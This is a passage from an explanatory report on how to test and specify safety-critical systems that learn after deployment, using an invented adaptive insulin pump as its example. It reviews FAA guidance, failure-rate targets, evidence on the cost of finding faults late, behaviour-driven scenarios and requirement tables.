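# Testing and executable specifications for safety-critical systems that learn after deployment

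## Safety-critical systems, and what changes when they go on learning

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Examples include aircraft flight controls, railway signalling, car brakes, chemical plant shutdown equipment and many medical devices. Engineers first write down what such a system must do, then build it and test it before anyone depends on it. This order assumes that the system in service is the same as the one that was tested. A machine-learning model can break that assumption, because its behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than rules written by a programmer, and the fitting can continue after deployment.

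Some regulators use the term more narrowly. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration circular on how makers of airliners can show that their systems are safe, defines a safety-critical function as one whose failure would be catastrophic. "Catastrophic" here means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The wider definition is more useful for this report because the FAA's would exclude a medical device whose failure would kill only its user.

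### An insulin pump that adapts to its wearer

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take sugar out of the blood, and many of them wear a pump that delivers it under the skin. The example here is an invented pump, and all figures given for it are illustrative. It has a glucose sensor that gives a reading every five minutes. A dosing model uses the recent readings, the insulin already given and any meal the wearer has entered to set the dose for the next five minutes. Each night the model adjusts its parameters using the day's record, so over some weeks it comes to fit the wearer's body and habits.

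*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and an insulin pump has two main ones. Too much insulin lowers blood sugar, which can cause confusion, seizures and unconsciousness quickly enough to kill a sleeping wearer. Too little lets blood sugar rise, and over many hours the blood can become dangerously acidic. A chemical plant's safety system can often shut the plant down and leave it there, but a pump that stops dosing exposes its wearer to the slower hazard of too little insulin.

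The sensor that guides an insulin pump measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, so its readings lag blood glucose by some minutes. It can also read falsely low if the wearer sleeps on it. A pump with a fixed model would then give a wrong dose that night, but a pump that learns may also carry the error into later doses.

### Faults, failures and the order of development

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure happens when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A fault is the defect that causes the failure, and it can lie dormant for years until some input triggers it. If the pump's code mishandles the change from summer time to winter time, that defect is the fault, and the dose repeated at two in the morning in late October is the failure. Testing before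 release lets engineers provoke failures where nobody gets hurt and find the faults that cause them.

On this account, a system can fail by violating its specification or by satisfying a specification that didn't properly describe what the system was for. Engineers check for the first failure through verification, which tests whether the system meets its requirements. They check for the second through validation, which in the FAA circular's sense means determining whether the requirements are correct and complete. If the pump's written requirement is to keep average glucose between 100 and 150 milligrams per decilitre, a pump that swings from 45 at night to 220 after lunch might pass verification. Engineers should have rejected that requirement during validation because it limits only the average.

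Any test also needs a test oracle, which is a means of deciding whether an observed output is right. For a pocket calculator, the oracle is arithmetic. An oracle for the pump is much harder to obtain, because the right dose at a given moment depends on how the wearer's glucose changes over the following hours and how it would have changed after a different dose.

Tests provide evidence only about the conditions they represent, so the manufacturer declares an operating domain, the conditions in which the system is fit for use. An airliner's operating domain includes the normal operating envelope in its flight manual and the weather it can reasonably be expected to meet. An insulin pump's might be limited to adults with type 1 diabetes who are not pregnant and are wearing a sensor no more than ten days old. The manufacturer then brings all of this together in a safety case, a structured argument,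 supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Engineers usually write requirements for the whole product, derive requirements for its parts, design the parts and write the code. Then they test from the smallest pieces to the whole. Unit tests check one piece of code alone, integration tests check pieces joined together, and system tests check the whole product against its original requirements. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the same process for aircraft, from aircraft requirements down to the design of a single item and back up through item, system and aircraft verification.

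Traceability means that an engineer can link each low-level requirement to the higher-level one it serves. A learned model breaks this link even if it never changes after release, because a neural network's thousands of weights come from training and nobody derives them from a requirement about glucose. According to the roadmap, a designer cannot trace the weights back to requirements, and failure analysis is also harder because engineers may be unable to identify the ways a learned component can fail. Any learned component has these problems, and learning after deployment adds to them.

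Conventional practice allows for change. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, divides a system's life into 16 phases from concept to decommissioning, and after a modification in service, work returns to whichever earlier phase the change affects. Avižienis and colleagues class every modification during use as maintenance, and treat maintenance as a development process. But they assume that an outside agent does this work, such as a repairman or someone loading new software. The pump's nightly adjustment has no such agent. It is development work by any reasonable reading, but it goes into use without an acceptance test.

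### Failure rates as targets

No engineer can promise that a system will never fail, so safety standards limit how often it may fail. IEC 61508 sets a target for each safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high, and grades these targets in four safety integrity levels (SILs). If a function is needed less than once a year, its target is a probability of failing when needed. For functions that act more often or run all the time, the target is a number of dangerous failures per hour.

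| Level | Probability of failure on demand (less than one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent demand or continuous operation) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Lundteigen gives the example of a function with a failure probability of 0.005 per demand, which puts it in the SIL 2 band. If the demand comes once a year, the function fails to stop the dangerous event at a rate of 1 × 0.005 per year, or once in 200 years. Engineers reverse this calculation to set a target. They estimate how often the event would occur without the function and decide how often they could tolerate it. The ratio of these two rates determines the required level.

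Aviation ties the allowed failure rate to the severity of the outcome. Under the FAA circular, a failure condition that significantly cuts safety margins should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less. The figure falls to 10⁻⁷ for a condition that could kill a small number of people and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last figure by starting from an overall objective of less than one accident in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, dividing that allowance among them gives each 10⁻⁹. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so what a manufacturer can claim before release depends heavily on the statistics of failure-free testing.

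For a sense of scale, put 10,000 of the imaginary pumps into use around the clock. They run for 87.6 million hours a year. At 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, that makes about nine dangerous failures a year across the fleet. (Medical devices have a sector standard of their own, so the band serves only as a yardstick.)

These rates suit parts that wear out at random. But systematic faults, such as a mistake in the code, are in every copy of the product from the first day, and Lundteigen notes that reliability calculations cannot always include them. A SIL therefore also dictates how strict the design methods, tools and procedures must be. Similarly, where a system is too complex to test in every state, the FAA circular points to "development assurance", a planned set of checks on requirements, design and implementation that become more rigorous as the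 harm a malfunction could do increases. The circular treats the numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement, never a replacement for it.

A learned dosing model's mistakes are systematic in that the same parameters and inputs will produce the same wrong dose. Learning in service also makes it unclear what a failure rate describes. The FAA averages over all the aeroplanes of a type. The pumps leave the factory as one type, but after a month of nightly adjustment each may hold a different dosing model, and a failure rate for the fleet then averages over thousands of models.

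### Four kinds of change after release

A system can "change after deployment" in quite different ways, and the kind of change determines how far its pre-release tests still apply.

In the simplest case, the model updates itself in use, as the pump does every night. Such a product is a learning system, meaning that its behaviour keeps changing through learning while it is in service.

Alternatively, the manufacturer can collect data from pumps in use, retrain the model on its own computers, and ship the result as a new version. Each version is a fixed system, meaning that its learned model does not change while in service. The manufacturer can run the full set of tests on each version before anybody wears it, but improvements have to wait for the next release.

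Stored data can also change what a system does while its model stays the same. Many agents built on large language models (programs in which a text-generating model plans and carries out tasks) save notes from earlier sessions and feed them back in as input. The model's weights stay fixed, but the same request can produce a different action in March than it did in January. The pump's settings, such as the amount of insulin per gram of carbohydrate, are a simpler example. If a doctor enters the setting, a person has decided on the change, and the manufacturer can test the permitted range beforehand. But if the system writes its own notes or settings from experience, its behaviour changes through learning, and a test of the model alone will miss that change.

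Finally, the system may stay fixed while its conditions change. Engineers use the term drift for a change over time in the data a system receives, or in the relation between those data and the right answer. A wearer who starts working night shifts gives the pump unfamiliar patterns of meals and sleep, which is drift in the data. A wearer who starts a course of steroids may need more insulin for the same meal and glucose reading, which is drift in the relation between the data and the right dose. Drift is the best argument for letting the pump learn, because a fixed model would keep giving doses that suited the wearer's previous routine or health.

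### The FAA's line between learned and learning AI

The FAA roadmap, first released in August 2024 (FAA, 2024), distinguishes learned AI from learning AI, and the first two of these changes fall on either side of that distinction. Learned AI is static in the operating environment, and its training and safety assurance take place before use. Learning AI is dynamic in that environment because the learning mechanism is part of the system. The FAA avoided the common terms "offline" and "online" learning because readers might take "online" to mean learning over the Internet.

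The distinction between learned and learning AI depends on whether every new version can go through assurance. With learned AI, the developer may retrain on data from service as often as it likes, provided that each new version is assured, so the work of assurance limits how often new versions can appear. Existing practice also covers drift. The developer must consider the range of conditions over the product's whole life, and the ordinary programme for safety in service deals with departures from that range. With learning AI, the roadmap says, "it is not possible to qualify each version", so assurance has to address the learning itself. In the imaginary fleet, ten thousand pumps that adjust every night would produce 3.65 million new dosing models a year, each in use by the next morning.

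The roadmap leaves open how to assure the learning. Assurance would have to happen in the operating environment or as part of the learning process, and the agency regards this as a research topic. The agency warns that a system may adapt in ways that worsen its performance, or may learn something anomalous or inaccurate, or something that does not generalise. It suggests that new regulations may be necessary, for instance to require active monitoring or recurrent certification.

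An agent with a memory does not fit either of the two definitions well. Its model is static, which suggests learned AI. But according to a footnote in the roadmap, the critical difference is whether the algorithm is under the designer's direct control or adapts in the operational environment, and an agent that writes its own notes adapts. The footnote's test is better for safety purposes because the patient or passenger is affected by the behaviour of the whole system, whether the change is in the model or in the notes.

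### What the pump's manufacturer can test before sale

Much of the pump is ordinary engineering. The manufacturer can run the motor until it wears out, block the tubing to see if the alarm sounds, compare the sensor with laboratory blood tests, and put the code that doesn't change through unit, integration and system tests. It can also try the model the pump ships with on records from past patients and on simulated patients. But the records contain only the glucose that followed the dose a patient received, not the glucose that would have followed the new model's dose.

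The manufacturer can also test the learning procedure itself, rather than any one model it produces, by running the nightly adjustment through years of simulated life, with missed meals, false low readings and sudden illness, and checking where the parameters end up. The value of this test depends on the simulator and on whether it includes whatever later goes wrong. A clinical trial uses real people but is short and small. Three hundred wearers over six months supply about 1.3 million hours of use. A pump with 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour would most likely have none in that time, and so would a pump with a failure rate several times higher.

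The manufacturer cannot test the model that a particular wearer will have on day 200, because the data that will shape it do not exist yet. But the manufacturer can test some limits that hold however the model changes. If separate code caps the insulin delivered in any hour, and learning cannot alter that code, a test of the cap before sale is still valid on day 200. However, the cap has to allow the largest dose a wearer may need after a meal, and the same dose could be fatal to a sleeping wearer with low blood sugar.

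## The case for finding faults early in development

Many safety engineers prefer to concentrate their effort early in development. They hold that most dangerous faults enter with the requirements and that each later stage builds on them, so a late repair means redoing design, tests and the evidence for certification. A pump manufacturer's final tests before sale, for example, may expose a fault that entered two years earlier.

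Suppose the imaginary pump's requirements give the sensor's lag behind blood glucose as five minutes, when in some wearers it is fifteen. If a reviewer notices the error, fixing it means changing one number. If nobody notices until the final tests, the dosing algorithm, the simulated patients and the expected results of hundreds of tests all depend on the wrong lag. The engineers then have to redesign the algorithm and repeat the tests, and the manufacturer has to revise the safety case. If the error reaches customers, some of them will get the wrong dose before anyone corrects it.

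Faults found early in development may be cheaper to repair. Checking for faults at every stage may also make the finished product safer by leaving fewer of them in it. This safety benefit could exist even if late repairs cost no more than early ones.

### From requirements review to hardware in the loop

In a requirements review, people who did not write the requirements check them for gaps, contradictions and untestable statements. A reviewer might notice that an insulin pump must stop delivery when glucose falls below 70 milligrams per decilitre (an illustrative figure), but that no requirement covers a sensor that sends no reading. Some teams also write executable specifications, which a machine can run, and this helps them find contradictions before any code exists for the system itself.

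In hazard analysis, engineers start from a harm and work back to its possible causes. An insulin overdose during sleep could come from a falsely high reading, a meal the wearer entered twice, a motor that keeps running after its command has ended, or a learned parameter that has drifted too far. The engineers then write a requirement to prevent or detect each cause. For the learned parameter, they might require that the model's dose multiplier rise by no more than 3% in one night.

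Once there is code, engineers can use static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it. These tools look for defects such as a variable that is read before it has a value, or a possible division by zero. Some can cover every path through a piece of code, including paths no tester would think to try, but none can determine whether a dosing formula is right for patients.

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a small test, watches it fail, and then writes enough code to make it pass. A test for the pump might supply a reading of 90, a falling trend and a large dose given an hour ago, and check that the new dose is zero. Programmers have to know the right answer to write the test, so they tend to notice a vague requirement as soon as they start to code it.

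Engineers then add the real product to the simulation in stages. In model-in-the-loop testing, the dosing algorithm is still a design on an engineer's computer, connected to a simulated patient whose glucose responds to each dose. In software-in-the-loop testing, the pump's actual code replaces the design. If the two give different doses for the same simulated day, someone probably made a mistake when turning the design into code, such as confusing units. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the code runs on the pump's own processor while a test rig imitates the sensor's electrical signals in real time. This can reveal delays that a simulation on a fast desktop computer would not, such as a dose calculation that takes six minutes on the pump's processor and misses its five-minute deadline.

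### What several stages catch between them

Put 100 faults into a process with four stages, each of which removes half of the faults that reach it. The stages leave 50, then 25, then 12.5, then 6.25, so about 6 faults get through. If the manufacturer drops one stage, about 12 get through, and it makes no difference to the count which stage it drops. In general, if *N* faults enter and the stages remove fractions *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the number left is *N*(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

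The multiplication assumes that the stages are independent, meaning that each removes the same share of the remaining faults whatever the earlier stages missed. Real stages miss some of the same faults. Suppose that 10 of the 100 faults come from the mistaken belief about sensor lag, and that the reviewers, the programmers and the builders of the simulated patient all hold it, so no stage finds these ten. Each stage removes five-ninths of the other faults. The first stage then removes 50 faults, as in the simple calculation, so the manufacturer has no reason to suspect a problem. But after four stages between 13 and 14 faults remain instead of 6, including all ten from the shared belief. A fifth stage of the same kind would remove only about two more.

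Dependence between stages can also help. If review found only missing requirements and static analysis found only coding defects, two stages that each removed half of the faults could together remove them all. This is a good reason to combine different methods, and to have people who did not design the dosing algorithm build the simulated patient. Another weakness of the count is that it treats all faults alike, even though six remaining faults in the pump's menu colours would matter less than one in its dose limit.

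### Where dangerous faults enter

The claim that requirements are the main source of danger rests partly on evidence from Voyager and Galileo, two NASA missions to the outer planets. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Lutz (1993) traced the causes of 87 software errors from Voyager and 122 from Galileo. Engineers had found these errors during integration and system testing, and all of them had potentially significant or catastrophic effects. The most common causes were written requirements that differed from what the system needed to work, and developers' misunderstandings of how the software connected with the rest of the spacecraft.

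A second body of evidence comes from industrial plant. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analysed incidents in which control systems had failed for *Out of control* (2003), and left the analysis unchanged from a first edition in 1995. IPESearch's *Avoiding errors when designing safety systems* (2024) still counted it among the most cited publications on functional safety. FMLink, in *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, gives the primary causes of the 34 incidents:

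| Primary cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

Specification and design together make up the "three-fifths" of failures that were present before operation began. These percentages correspond to 15, 7, 5, 5 and 2 incidents, a total of 34, which is a small sample for such an influential finding. Even if HSE had drawn the incidents at random, the true share for specification could plausibly be between about 29% and 61%.

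Lutz's errors had also escaped every check before integration, and HSE's had escaped every check there was. Programmers find many of their own mistakes within hours, so those never enter such samples. The studies therefore don't show that most faults enter with the requirements, only that requirements faults are prominent among the dangerous ones that get through. That may be the more useful fact for a safety engineer. But integration and system tests found Lutz's 209 errors, so the errors are also evidence for late testing.

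A sample of all faults, dangerous or not, looks quite different. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) commissioned *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), for which interviewers asked makers of engineering design software where their bugs came from. Those who gave figures attributed 81.5% of bugs to coding and unit testing and 15.6% to requirements. Only four developers, from three companies, completed enough of the survey to supply these figures, and most of the firms that gave none didn't track them. Still, a project that perfected its requirements could have many faults left.

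### The evidence for writing tests first

Test-driven development is aimed mainly at the faults programmers introduce. *Realizing Quality Improvement through Test Driven Development* (Nagappan, Maximilien and colleagues, 2008) compared three teams at Microsoft and one at IBM that used the practice with similar projects that did not. Before release, the IBM team's defect density, the number of defects relative to the size of the code, was 0.61 times that of its comparison project. The ratios for the Microsoft teams were 0.38, 0.24 and 0.09. The teams estimated that initial development took 15 to 35% longer with the practice.

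These are large differences, but nobody assigned projects to one method or the other at random, and a team that volunteers for a demanding new practice may also be more careful in general. Maximilien and Williams, in *Assessing Test-Driven Development at IBM*, reported about half the defect rate of a similar earlier system. The earlier system's programmers had tested their units ad hoc, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of writing tests first from the effect of testing systematically. Sanchez, Williams and Maximilien, in *A Longitudinal Study of the Use of a Test-Driven Development Practice in Industry*, followed an IBM team through five years and more than ten releases and found that the improvement lasted. The team wrote its tests before or during coding, so the order may matter less than the method's name suggests. Maximilien and Williams took part in all three studies. A broader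 review of 32 experiments from 2000 to 2008, in universities and companies, also reported better quality with test-driven development.

None of this bears much on faults in the requirements. Maximilien and Williams studied a system built to a stable, standard specification, which designers of a new medical device tend to lack. If a programmer wrongly believes the sensor lags by five minutes, the test will assume the same lag and the code will pass.

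### The dispute over the cost of delay

The best-known figures for the cost of fixing faults late come from the software engineer Barry Boehm, who published them in 1976 and in a 1981 book. He drew on large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. In one summary of his data, a requirements fault that costs 1 unit to repair during requirements work costs 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. The cost rose less steeply in small projects.

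In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) searched for evidence that faults are harder to fix the later they are found, and identified nine sources that used data from real projects. Nearly all the other citations led back to Boehm, and most of the original data was no longer available to check. They cite a 2004 paper on NASA projects that listed nine earlier studies of repair costs. Only Boehm's used real project data, and several of the others were fictitious examples.

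Two tables in the NIST report also need to be read with care, because NIST labels them as examples. In one, the cost of repairing a requirements fault rises thirtyfold by the time the product is on sale. In the other, 70% of errors are introduced during requirements and early design. The developers NIST interviewed gave repair times that rose fivefold, from 2 hours for a requirements fault found immediately to 10 hours for one found after release.

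The report's much larger number, $59.5 billion a year, is an estimate of what the US economy loses because developers do not find every software error as soon as they introduce it. NIST projected it from an estimated combined loss of $5.85 billion in two groups of industries, transport equipment and financial services. In transport manufacturing, developers bore only $373 million of an estimated $1.84 billion loss, and the companies using the software bore the rest. Even a complete record of developers' repair hours would therefore leave out most of the loss from late faults.

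Menzies and colleagues then tested the rule on 171 projects from 45 organisations, completed between 2006 and 2014. Developers logged their working time by the minute and recorded the phases in which each defect was introduced and removed. The researchers divided the time spent on each review, inspection or test by the number of defects it removed. For requirements defects, the median was 13 minutes per defect in a requirements review, 10 in unit testing, 33 in integration testing and 24 in system testing. Times varied so widely that the researchers could not distinguish these medians statistically. Across all the comparisons, they found only one statistically significant increase, from 8 to 24 minutes, for planning defects that lasted until unit testing.

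The table shows the growth in the cost of repairing a requirements fault, with the cost of an immediate repair set to 1.

| Evidence | Coding or unit test | Integration or system test | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm's figures, in one summary | 10 | 50 | – |
| NIST, invented example | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| NIST, interviews | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Menzies and colleagues, medians | 0.8 to 1 | 1.8 to 2.5 | no data |

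The time taken by the slowest repairs rose somewhat more. One requirements defect in ten took more than 42 minutes to repair in a requirements review and more than 126 minutes in system testing. This threefold increase is far below fiftyfold. The method of measurement probably doesn't explain the flat result either. Dividing the time spent on a whole test phase by the few defects it finds tends to exaggerate how long late repairs take, yet there was still no steep rise.

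However, all 171 projects used the Team Software Process, in which developers review their own work against a checklist and then inspect each other's. The teams removed 44% of their defects before coding began. The study therefore compares early and late repairs among teams that were already looking for faults early, and it cannot show what happens to teams that don't. It does give slight support to early repair, because fixes that introduced new defects occurred almost entirely during testing and very rarely during inspections.

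### Whether the objection reaches safety-critical projects

The sample included 19 aviation projects and 15 on medical devices, but the typical project was small. Half of the projects lasted 61 days or less, and half of those that recorded their size produced no more than about 4,200 lines of code. The researchers found their subgroups too small to analyse separately. They had no data from after delivery and did not account for the severity of defects. They say they have no evidence either way on whether delay remains expensive for high-assurance software.

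One of the older studies they review covers a safety-critical missile defence system with a million lines of code. Its repair costs rose only slowly as work moved through implementation and testing, although changes to the design took about twice the effort of other changes. Boehm himself attributed the slow rise to a process that removed risks in the architecture early. A steep rise is therefore not inevitable, even in a large safety-critical project, but the developers seem to have avoided it by doing what advocates of early detection recommend.

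Repair time is also a poor measure of the work a late change requires when a regulator is involved. A ten-minute edit to the pump's dosing code could require the manufacturer to repeat weeks of hardware-in-the-loop runs and revise the safety case. This work probably grows as more evidence comes to depend on the faulty code. But neither NIST's interviews nor the logs of the 171 projects measure it separately, and a pump manufacturer who budgeted for a fiftyfold increase would be relying on data from 1970s projects. A better case for early detection in safety-critical work rests on the number of dangerous faults that reach users, for which Lutz and HSE provide modest but relevant evidence.

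### What early detection can reach in a learning system

Learning after deployment is another reason to look for faults early. If the pump's update rule, the code that adjusts its model, has a fault, every pump in use may learn a slightly wrong model every night. After a month, the manufacturer can fix the rule with a software update, but that leaves ten thousand damaged models in place. Each must be repaired separately or restored from an earlier copy, if the designers kept one.

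The methods already described can be applied to most of the parts around the model. The data pipeline, which collects and cleans the day's record, is ordinary code, so programmers can write tests for a meal that appears twice, a clock that goes back an hour, or a run of low readings from a wearer lying on the sensor. The update rule is also fixed code, although its output changes. Static analysis may be able to show that no input can raise the dose multiplier by more than the permitted 3% a night. A careful reviewer would then point out that 3% a night compounds to 81% over 20 nights, so the requirements also need a limit on the total increase.

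Engineers can treat the pump's safeguards in the same way. A runtime monitor checks the running system and reports when it has broken, or is about to break, a stated condition. A fallback controller is a simpler, verified component that takes over when the monitor intervenes. Neither has to learn, so the manufacturer can run the monitor on thousands of simulated failures, confirm that it responds, and test the switch to the fallback controller with the hardware in the loop.

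None of these methods can be applied to the models that the system will produce on later nights. This matters because changes in service can be dangerous even when people choose to make them. In HSE's analysis, 7 of the 34 incidents began with a change after commissioning.

The requirements will also be incomplete on the day of release. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, argue that developers of complex embedded systems, especially spacecraft, keep discovering requirements during and after deployment. Suppose some wearers discover they can get extra insulin by entering a meal they haven't eaten. The pipeline records the entry correctly and the update rule stays within its limits. But glucose rises less than it would after a real meal, so the model adapts by giving less insulin for each gram of carbohydrate, and after a few weeks the wearer gets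 too little for real meals. Engineers who foresaw the trick could write a requirement against it and test the update rule on false meal entries before release. If engineers first learn of it from a clinic, the models in those wearers' pumps will already have adapted to it, each to a different degree.

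## The case for specifications that a machine can run

Engineers usually write requirements in English and check them by reading. The Voyager, Galileo and HSE studies found dangerous requirements faults that such checks had missed. An executable specification, which a machine can run, may expose some of these faults early. Engineers can also use it later to judge any version of the product, including versions that did not exist when they wrote it. This is especially useful for a pump whose dosing model changes every night.

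The example below is a single requirement that the imaginary pump deliver no insulin while glucose is below 70 milligrams per decilitre. The pump's figures remain illustrative, but 70 is a realistic threshold. *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2017), which includes a case study of automatic insulin delivery, gives 70 to 180 as the typical healthy range.

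### Simulating behaviour and checking it

Some executable specifications simulate a system by computing what it should do in response to an input, such as a glucose reading. Others take a record of what the system did and check whether that behavior was acceptable.

Suppose a specification sets the insulin dose to zero when glucose is 100 mg/dL or less, and to one unit for every 50 mg/dL above that. A machine can simulate a pump from this rule, and at a reading of 200 the simulated pump gives two units. The requirement "no insulin below 70" doesn't determine the dose at 200, so a machine can't simulate a pump from that requirement alone. It can still check a year of readings and doses against the requirement in moments. *Executable Interval Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) gives two conditions for running a logical formula as a computation. Some behaviour must satisfy the formula, and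 the formula must be deterministic, which roughly means that it fixes what happens next. "No insulin below 70" meets only the first condition.

Some sources use the word "executable" more narrowly. In *Comparative Study of Eight Formal Specifications of the Message Authenticator Algorithm* (2018), it means that an interpreter can evaluate the specification, or a compiler can turn it into a program, to produce results. The Surfing Complexity blog post *You can specify even when you can't implement* (2024) explains that specifications in TLA+, a mathematical language for modelling systems, describe permitted behaviour and can't be executed. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) concludes that executability is not a well-defined mathematical concept, because a specification may mix parts that run with parts that don't. According to *Report on the Aachen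 OCL Meeting* (2014), the designers of OCL, a language for stating constraints on software, agreed to allow constructs that no machine can run, provided that users can tell from the syntax which parts are executable.

### Given-When-Then scenarios

Behaviour-driven development (BDD) grew out of test-driven development in the mid-2000s. Rose (2026), in *Effective Behavior Driven Development*, divides it into three practices. In discovery, developers and the people who need the software work through concrete examples of what it should do. In formulation, they turn each example into a short scenario that both groups can read. In automation, programmers write the code that runs each scenario as a test. A scenario for the pump might be:

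```
Given the pump is in automatic mode
And the last glucose reading was 75
When the sensor sends a reading of 68
Then the pump delivers 0 units in the next five minutes
```

A tool such as Cucumber matches each line to a function a programmer wrote. The functions for the "Given" lines set up a simulated pump, the "When" function sends it the reading, and the "Then" function compares the dose with zero.

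This scenario tests only one reading, so a pump that stopped insulin at 68 and no other value would pass. The newsletter Computer Things objects to example tests in general because some wrong programs will still pass, however many examples programmers add. Readers can also misinterpret the English in a scenario because, as Liu (2024) points out in *Integrating Behavioural and Formal Specifications*, scenarios have a fixed structure but no defined syntax. One programmer might take "automatic mode" to include the minutes after the wearer requests a dose by hand, and another might not.

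Hazard analysis is one source of scenarios. *Combining STPA and BDD for Safety Analysis and Verification in Agile Development* (Wang and Wagner, 2018) joins BDD to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An STPA analyst lists control actions that could be hazardous, such as delivering insulin when glucose is low, and works out how each could happen. In the combined method, a safety analyst, a developer and a business analyst meet to turn the hazardous actions into scenarios.

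Wang and Wagner tried this with 44 students at the University of Stuttgart. They divided the students into four groups according to Java programming experience, without random assignment. Two groups used BDD, and the other two used ordinary acceptance testing, writing criteria in a text document and running the tests by hand. The code came from two Lego vehicles, one that parked itself and one that stopped and started at crossroads. Each group received 30 unsafe control actions. The students spent half an hour writing tests for them, half an hour running the tests, and half an hour explaining the tests to students from another group, who played the business analysts.

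Wang and Wagner measured fault detection with mutation testing, in which a tool plants small faults in the code and records how many the tests catch. They found no significant difference between the methods (*p* = 0.472 for one vehicle and 0.359 for the other). The methods also did not differ significantly in the speed of writing tests or in the share of code that the tests exercised. But the students rated communication much higher with BDD. On a scale from −2 to +2, the BDD groups averaged 1.27 and 1.18, compared with −0.05 and 0.01 for the other groups (*p* < 0.00001).

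The fault-detection result is only weak evidence that scenarios don't help. Wang and Wagner thought the code was so simple that a reviewer could easily have found the planted faults. Students using BDD spent between a quarter and half of their time on the tool's rules for structure and naming. They also wrote their scenarios for code that already existed, whereas BDD normally begins with the scenarios. The communication result has a different weakness. Wang and Wagner based the questionnaire on a book about specification by example, and some of the questionnaire items describe features that BDD has by design, such as an obvious link between tests and code.

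*Behavior Driven Development for Airborne Software Engineering*, by Zaeske, Beck and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Clausthal University of Technology, applies scenarios to avionics. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires developers to have test cases for every high-level requirement in both normal and abnormal conditions. If the requirement is itself the test, nobody has to keep a separate record linking the two. The researchers took the published requirements for a system that warns pilots of small aircraft about terrain and wrote them in Gherkin, the language of Given-When-Then.

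Gherkin has no "or", so the researchers had to split some requirements into several scenarios. A requirement that a pump stop if glucose is below 70 or the tubing is blocked, for example, would need two. Other requirements covered a range, such as heights between 200 and 2,000 feet above the terrain, and a test at one height gives little evidence about the others. To test these, they generated a set of random aircraft states, which each line of the scenario then adjusts to fit. They guessed that a hundred states might be enough.

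Rules that must hold at all times were harder, because a test can show that certain inputs don't break a rule but can't prove that no input will. The standard for terrain-warning equipment accepts tests on representative inputs, so this didn't stop the trial. When the team reread its scenarios some weeks later, it found them easy to maintain. But Zaeske and colleagues report no comparison of faults with and without BDD. Their trial shows that engineers can write avionics requirements in this form, but not whether the resulting software is safer.

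### Requirement tables and state machines

"No insulin below 70" is a rule that must hold at all times, and a table can state it for every reading at once. Engineers at the US Naval Research Laboratory developed a tabular method called Software Cost Reduction (SCR) from the late 1970s, originally for the flight software of the A-7 attack aircraft. A simplified table in that style might read:

| Condition | Insulin in the next five minutes |
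|---|---|
| Glucose below 70 | None |
| Glucose above 70 | The model's dose, up to a fixed maximum |
| No reading for 20 minutes | A preset background dose |

A tool can check whether the conditions cover every case and whether any overlap. This table fails both checks. It has no row for a reading of exactly 70. And if "glucose" means the latest reading received, two rows apply when the sensor sends a reading of 65 and then sends nothing for 20 minutes. One row specifies no insulin and the other specifies the background dose. A doctor has to decide which is safer, because the tool can only find the conflict.

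For behaviour that depends on what has already happened, engineers can use a state machine. The pump might have a "delivering" state and a "suspended" state, and move to "suspended" when a reading falls below 70. Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed the Requirements State Machine Language (RSML) in the early 1990s while specifying TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. RSML gives the conditions for each change of state in a small table, in which any one column is enough to cause the change. For the pump to resume delivery, the table might be:

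| From "suspended" to "delivering" | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose is at least 80 | True | True |
| Glucose has risen for 15 minutes | True | Either |
| The wearer has pressed "resume" | Either | True |

A machine can simulate the pump's changes of state from these rules before anyone builds the pump. Engineers could feed the simulation a night of readings that hover between 68 and 72. If delivery resumed at 70, the simulated pump would keep switching on and off, which is a good reason to set the threshold for resuming at 80.

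State machines can also be combined with scenarios. *Behaviour-driven formal model development*, from the VALU3S research project on checking automated systems, describes a method in which a specialist builds a mathematical model of a system and proves that it meets the safety requirements. The specialist then runs scenarios from experts in the field against the model to check that it also does its job. The scenarios matter because a pump that never delivered insulin would satisfy "no insulin below 70". Engineers have applied the method to a new standard for railway operations. According to VALU3S, it suits behaviour triggered by events better than continuous or data-driven functions, so it would suit the pump's alarms and changes of state better than its dosing model.

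### Structured English that a tool translates into logic

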